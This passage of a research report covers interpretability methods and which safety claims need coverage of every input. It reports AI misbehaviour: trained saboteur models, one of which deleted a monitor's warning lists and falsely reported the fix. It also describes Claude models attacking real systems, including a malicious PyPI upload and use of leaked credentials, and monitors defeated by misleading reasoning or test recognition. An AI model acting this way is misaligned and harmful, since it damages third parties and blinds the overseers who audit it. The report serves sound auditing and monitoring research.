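The estimator would also need a description of the inputs. The random-network experiments used a normal distribution, which a short formula describes exactly. The rules of a board game or simulated environment can also be specified exactly, but nobody has a comparable formula for the text and images that a frontier model receives. Wu and colleagues list handling distributions known only through examples as an open problem. An audience member at Hilton's talk suggested that real threats would be more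 complex and interactive. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover many steps and any program the model runs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

ARC's latest theoretical results are mixed. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, by a logarithmic factor. The squared error from N samples falls in proportion to 1/N, so adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a sum that grows without limit. ARC asked whether a mechanistic method could keep the corresponding sum finite. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is possible for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC's weaker conjecture,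 that mechanistic estimates can at least match sampling, is still open.

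## Whether models can be trained to be easier to explain

Nearly every part of a trained network slightly affects nearly every other part, which makes proofs, verifiers and mechanistic estimates all difficult to use. Developers could train networks to have fewer of these effects. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI with small language models in which most weights are exactly zero.

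### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream. In OpenAI's sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, and the share it keeps shrinks over roughly the first half of training. Having only a few connections per neuron should discourage superposition.

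The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

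In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, a "detector" neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, while a "type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the text in between.
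3. The head copies the type neuron's signal to the end of the text, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. To turn the circuit into a worst-case explanation, someone would have to show that the other 32 can't change the answer on any input. They would then have to examine the parts at the other end of those connections, which have inputs of their own. In a dense model, though, the same check would start with thousands of connections.

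Such an explanation can already predict some of a model's mistakes, as a circuit for closing lists shows. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list nested inside another. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head uses a high average to detect nesting. This suggests that extra open brackets in a comment should make the model treat a simple list as nested, and that a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model treats the list as simple. Both attacks worked, and the dilution attack also worked on the full model and on dense models of similar ability.

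An explanation that researchers found on a narrow set of prompts correctly predicted failures outside that set. These predictions said only that certain failures exist, which one example can confirm. The explanation doesn't show that the model has no other way to get brackets wrong. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they examined closely because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. The list circuit's components have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, including those the simplified account leaves out.

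### A stricter ablation test

Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing the activity of every node outside it with that node's average over all the training data. Earlier tests of the indirect-object circuit used averages over sentences from the same task instead.

If every prompt in a task contains an unfinished string, the average activation over those prompts can carry the information that a string is open, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that detect this. Averaging over all the training data removes most of that information. Resample ablation with a paired prompt has a similar weakness. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the test would miss the part of the model that copies the name.

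Even the stricter test isn't a worst-case test, because it uses one fixed replacement value and averages the results over prompts from the task. Suppose a component outputs 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all others. Its average output is 0.001, so replacing its output with that average would make almost no difference on ordinary prompts, and the search would leave the component out of the circuit. But the component might still determine what the full model does on the rare token.

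Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two conditions. First, if two values of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, it must be possible to replace its value with any value it took on the training data without affecting performance. The OpenAI circuits met the first condition only on some tasks, and early results suggested that the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. Causal scrubbing samples its replacement values, so a test of ordinary length could still miss the component that is active on one token in 10,000.

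Another weakness of the search is that it rewards a circuit for doing the task well, not for agreeing with the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication by Drori, shows how much this can matter. Drori trained sparse models on short stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

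In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, as in a sentence where Leo is at the store and Mia urges "him". Drori's search prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on such prompts and 81% when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second method. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong.

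Drori's results show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without describing the model, even when the model is sparse. They don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, because the problem may lie in Drori's method. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also replaced nodes with zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful.

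A reader of Drori's post suggested having an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. This would prevent the search from picking ablations whose effects happen to cancel. Gross and colleagues used a similar method, pessimal ablation, in their proofs. But the reader recommends making the adversary use one choice for a whole batch of prompts, a restriction that a worst-case bound can't include. Without that restriction, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

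### The cost of sparse models

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The fast units are inefficient when nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect better code to help, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space. In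 *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that setting weights to zero is a simple way to guarantee that no interfering connections remain, but comes at "a terrible cost".

The 2025 paper reports difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as a challenge. Researchers have trained somewhat larger models that are less sparse. Those in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) have about 416 million weights and predict steps in computer-checked proofs. The sparsest has about 42 million nonzero weights, or 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models.

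Other follow-up work looks at inputs beyond a single task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a method that uses a language model to explain individual weights across the full training distribution. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models pass its two checks for interpretability, far more than in dense models. Explanations that cover the training distribution are closer to what a safety claim needs than a circuit for one task, but that distribution still leaves out inputs an attacker might invent.

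### Bridges to existing models

Since companies will keep using dense models, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from them as one way to avoid the extra compute that sparse models need. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, small networks that translate between the activity of a dense model and a sparse one at each layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model, switch to the other partway through, and still produce nearly the same output as the dense model.

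Gao and colleagues then tested whether a change to the sparse model would carry over to the dense one. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

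For frontier models, they suggest building a bridged model for one important kind of input, such as prompts involving deception or refusal, and using it in a safety case. Limiting the inputs this way would take fewer resources, but the explanation would again hold only for the chosen distribution. The bridge would also need its own error bound before anyone could use the sparse model to rule out a behaviour in the dense one.

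### Gao's case for fuller understanding

If sparse models can't compete with frontier models, the case for building them depends on what researchers can learn from them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives a personal view of why full understanding is worth pursuing. In one argument, Gao compares it to having a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program while it runs and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Programmers without one print a few values at a time and piece together a picture that may be misleading. Gao thinks full understanding would be especially useful when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, for example when the model may be scheming.

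Gao also expects the first artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, and thinks safety methods are more likely to carry over to it if developers know why those methods work.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure their progress. They can replace a feature's activity with what its explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much the model's performance drops. Every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can move to stricter ones as methods improve. Gao thinks the main obstacle is social, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older one.

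This is a reasonable plan, but a test that every method fails can't show which method is closest to passing. For now, researchers have to optimise against the weaker tests, and Drori's results show that a search can find misleading circuits that do well on them.

Google DeepMind doubts that models designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao and colleagues largely agree about their own method. The two groups disagree more about whether researchers can learn anything about large models from small interpretable ones. Gao hopes that an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns and help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. Google DeepMind worries that toy models and very small language models are so unlike frontier models that researchers may study quirks that don't generalise.

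The dilution attack is some evidence for Gao's side, because a flaw found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. But those dense models were about as weak as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit what anyone could learn from small examples.

### Fine-tuning to suppress noise

Developers could also keep a dense model and train it further to reduce the structureless error that makes proofs loose. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he was advising projects on whether fine-tuning could suppress this error enough to make proofs possible.

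The four-number model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely illustrates why this might help. Its leftover error was 1.85, but one of the methods that need less computation gave a bound of 97 by multiplying limits on four leftover matrices. If fine-tuning halved every entry in those matrices, the bound would fall by a factor of 16, to about 6. That is less than the gap of about 7 between neighbouring numbers, so the previously useless bound could be used to prove that the head gives more weight to the larger of two neighbouring numbers.

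The model's answers would hardly change, but they would be easier to prove correct. A weight that is exactly zero helps even more, because it adds nothing to any error bound, whatever the input. Weight-sparse models may therefore be good candidates for compact proofs, although Gao and colleagues tested theirs only by ablation.

Fine-tuning can't simply remove the noise that comes from circuits the model needs on other inputs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes training existing models further to concentrate the circuit for one behaviour. That could make the circuit easier to study, but a bound over all inputs would still have to limit the effect of everything outside that circuit.

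### Training on mechanistic estimates

ARC wants to change the training signal. Ordinary training runs a model on sampled inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce its loss on them. In mechanistic training, a program would estimate the average loss from the weights and adjust them to reduce that estimate.

Training models on mechanistic estimates instead of samples could matter most for rare events. Suppose a dangerous event occurs on one input in 10 billion, and a developer trains a model on a billion inputs. The chance that the event appears in training is about 10%, so the model will probably never learn to avoid it. A good mechanistic estimate could include the event even if nobody finds an input that causes it. The Alignment Research Center hopes that training on such estimates would produce models that avoid deceptive alignment, and expects these models to generalise differently from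 those trained on samples.

So far ARC has shown only that such training is possible. It used cumulant propagation to estimate how much the outputs of two networks of different widths would differ. It then trained one network to imitate the other by reducing that estimate. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The estimates could also become less accurate as training moves the network away from random weights.

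Training may also exploit the estimator's mistakes. If the estimator underestimates the loss for some weights, training the model to reduce the estimate will tend to push it towards those weights. A developer would need an estimator that stays accurate on models trained to score well on it, which is harder than being accurate on randomly chosen networks.

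## Which safety claims need coverage of every input

Covering every input takes a lot of resources, whether developers prove bounds for existing models or train new models that are easier to explain. Most safety work doesn't need it. Developers can use interpretability for five main purposes, and how much coverage they need depends on the claim they want to make.

| Use | Example of a claim | Inputs the evidence has to cover |
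|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | This model has a hidden goal | One case that reveals the flaw |
| Explaining an incident | The model attacked because it thought it had permission | The incident and close variations on it |
| Predicting the effect of a fix | A reminder will keep the model within its task | The situations in which developers will rely on the fix |
| Monitoring in use | This monitor will catch an attack | Whatever arrives, including inputs that someone designed to evade the monitor |
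| Ruling out dangerous behaviour | No prompt will make this model sabotage its developer | Every input in the domain |

An explanation that holds only on known inputs can be enough to find a flaw or explain an incident, because both involve showing that the model does something on particular inputs. Ruling out a behaviour means claiming that no input produces it, so the explanation has to cover every input. Fixes and monitors have to work on inputs that developers haven't seen, but they can still be useful if they sometimes fail.

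### Finding a hidden goal

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to find it. They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model came to do whatever it had been taught that reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

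Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it by using sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team didn't find it, but could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

Interpretability only had to suggest what the goal might be, because a team could then check the idea with ordinary prompts. Nothing in the rest of the network could overturn a confirmed result. But the experiment involved one model and one goal, and the successful teams had several kinds of evidence, so it gives little idea of how often interpretability alone would find a hidden goal or how reassuring a failed search should be.

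Interpretability has also provided evidence of flaws in a model that nobody had deliberately misaligned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while Claude Mythos Preview was breaking rules.

### An audit of three saboteurs

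When an audit finds nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found a real problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends measuring this by planting known flaws in models and checking whether auditors find them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audits this way. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and used two benign versions for comparison. When the auditors asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

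An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the benign ones.

The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summaries. Suppose 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1. The average is 1.09, close to a harmless model's score. Average faithfulness can hide a circuit's failures in the same way.

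Bowman missed some evidence too. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued the text with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The audit relied on what the models did and wrote, not on their internal activity, so it isn't a test of interpretability. It does show that a clean audit can prove little, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still have about a 5% chance of catching three out of three. These saboteurs also didn't try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be harder when models sabotage subtly, conceal their goals or recognise tests.

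### Explaining an incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

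Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the investigators wanted to know whether this belief explained the attack. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps during the incident.

The investigators also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

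Interpretability tools gave weaker evidence. One tool measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where Mythos 5 was describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Another tool translates internal activity into English paragraphs. Its translations indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 steps (19%) where the model's text called it simulated.

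Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the translation tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The investigators needed only an accurate account of a few long transcripts, not an explanation that holds on every input, but even that account was difficult to produce. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack because they believed their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Nobody disputes that Mythos 5 uploaded the package, but a claim about why it did so needs much better evidence, even for a single case.

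### Predicting what a fix will do

A good explanation of an incident should help predict which changes would have prevented it. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. If this assumption explains the attack, more evidence that the company is real should make no difference, while evidence that the model lacks permission should stop the attack.

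Anthropic found roughly this when it edited the transcript. Opus 4.7 interacted with the target in 69% of unedited replays and in 67% when the investigators added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A firmer note in the user's instructions reduced it to zero.

These tests support the explanation for one transcript, but a developer needs to know whether a fix will work in later ones. With Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A developer who had tested only the first case would have greatly overestimated how well the fix works. To avoid this mistake, developers need to test across the conditions of normal use,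 including long sessions, but they don't need a bound over every input.

### Monitoring in use

Anthropic also tested its current monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two. A newer set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

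Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn about this weakness in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which studies a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated versions of that incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A monitor that looks for stated intent to harm could miss such an attack.

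How often a monitor can acceptably fail depends on how much damage a failure would allow. If a model deletes a file that has a backup, an alarm an hour later may be soon enough, but the monitor has to catch the model's first attempt to release a dangerous pathogen design. The claim that it always will is a claim of absence about the model and the monitor together, because it means that no input leads the model to make an attempt that the monitor misses.

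### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers would most like to rule out dangerous behaviour altogether, but tests alone can't do that. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research when it tested three Anthropic models in realistic settings. But it noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss such behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes more modest claims. It argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low. This difference makes sense, because sampled tests are much better at finding a problem that appears everywhere than one that needs a rare trigger.

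None of the report's eight main claims about misalignment concerns the model's internal mechanisms. The case against pervasive misalignment has four parts: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Interpretability can contribute evidence to an alignment assessment, but it isn't a separate part of the argument. The report doesn't rely on a worst-case explanation of a model.

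Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

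The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but other evidence supports the doubts it raised. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's September investigation found that its audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

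An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of this problem. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack, nobody needs to know which inputs would make it try. But this argument also depends on showing that something is absent, and a model might hide an ability during tests. The argument also gets harder to defend as models improve.

### Whether partial checks add up

Developers who can't rule out a behaviour with one method usually combine several. If two independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases, only 1% get past both. If the checks fail on the same inputs, 10% still get through. In general,

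P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

A second check therefore helps only to the extent that it catches cases the first one missed. Suppose 5% of dangerous cases get past every check, and each check also misses another 5% at random. Two checks together miss about 5.3% of dangerous cases, and ten still miss 5%.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how checks can share a weakness. The model's written reasoning misled the monitors that Anthropic later tested on it and contributed to the company's mistaken first account of the incident. Another monitor that read the same text might have helped little. A model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could likewise defeat several behavioural audits at once.

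The way people set up a test can also remove more than one safeguard at once. Security exercises normally run without the classifiers that block cyberattacks, so in Anthropic's incidents an accidental internet connection left little to prevent harm to outsiders. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise, and the classifiers were off there too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

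Interpretability could therefore be valuable even without worst-case explanations. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity could catch cases where the written reasoning is misleading. Such a monitor could use signals like the 44 steps where Anthropic's translation tool contradicted Mythos 5's text, if those signals prove reliable.

Developers could measure how much a second check adds by running both checks on the same set of known failures and counting the ones both miss. In a small example from the saboteur audit, Bowman caught two models that the automated summaries had missed. But Bowman was reading conversations that the automated auditor had generated and scored, so both would have missed any sabotage that those conversations didn't provoke.

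Even a good result on known failures might not hold against an attacker or a capable model trying to get past every check.

### Claims limited to certain inputs or a stated probability

A developer can make a claim of absence easier to support by narrowing the set of inputs it covers. This works if something reliably keeps other inputs out. For example, a program might accept only forms with a fixed set of possible entries, which a verifier could check. In Anthropic's incidents, the boundary failed. A claim that Claude behaves safely in an isolated exercise might have been true, but it wouldn't have protected anyone, because the exercise wasn't isolated.

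A developer could instead state a probability, so that readers can weigh the chance of a failure against the harm it would do. The probability means little unless the developer also says which situations it covers. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from research, testing and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or about 1 for every 69 million transcripts searched. In UK AISI's exercise, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%. The two counts used different standards of severity, but much of the difference must come from the situations, since few of Anthropic's transcripts involved a model with both an order to attack and internet access.

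A probability also depends on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that a new model is a saboteur, and they run an audit that never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90% of saboteurs, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it catches 37%, the chance falls only to 3.2%. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, even 0.5% may be too high. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to reach much smaller probabilities, but so far they have done so only for random networks.

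Neither kind of limit helps much if attackers can send any input, because there is then no boundary to enforce and no fixed distribution over which to define a probability. A developer who wants to promise that no prompt will ever get dangerous instructions out of an unmonitored model needs a bound that holds on every input. If a separate system checks each answer before release, the developer can base the promise on that system instead, but that system must catch every dangerous answer the model might give.
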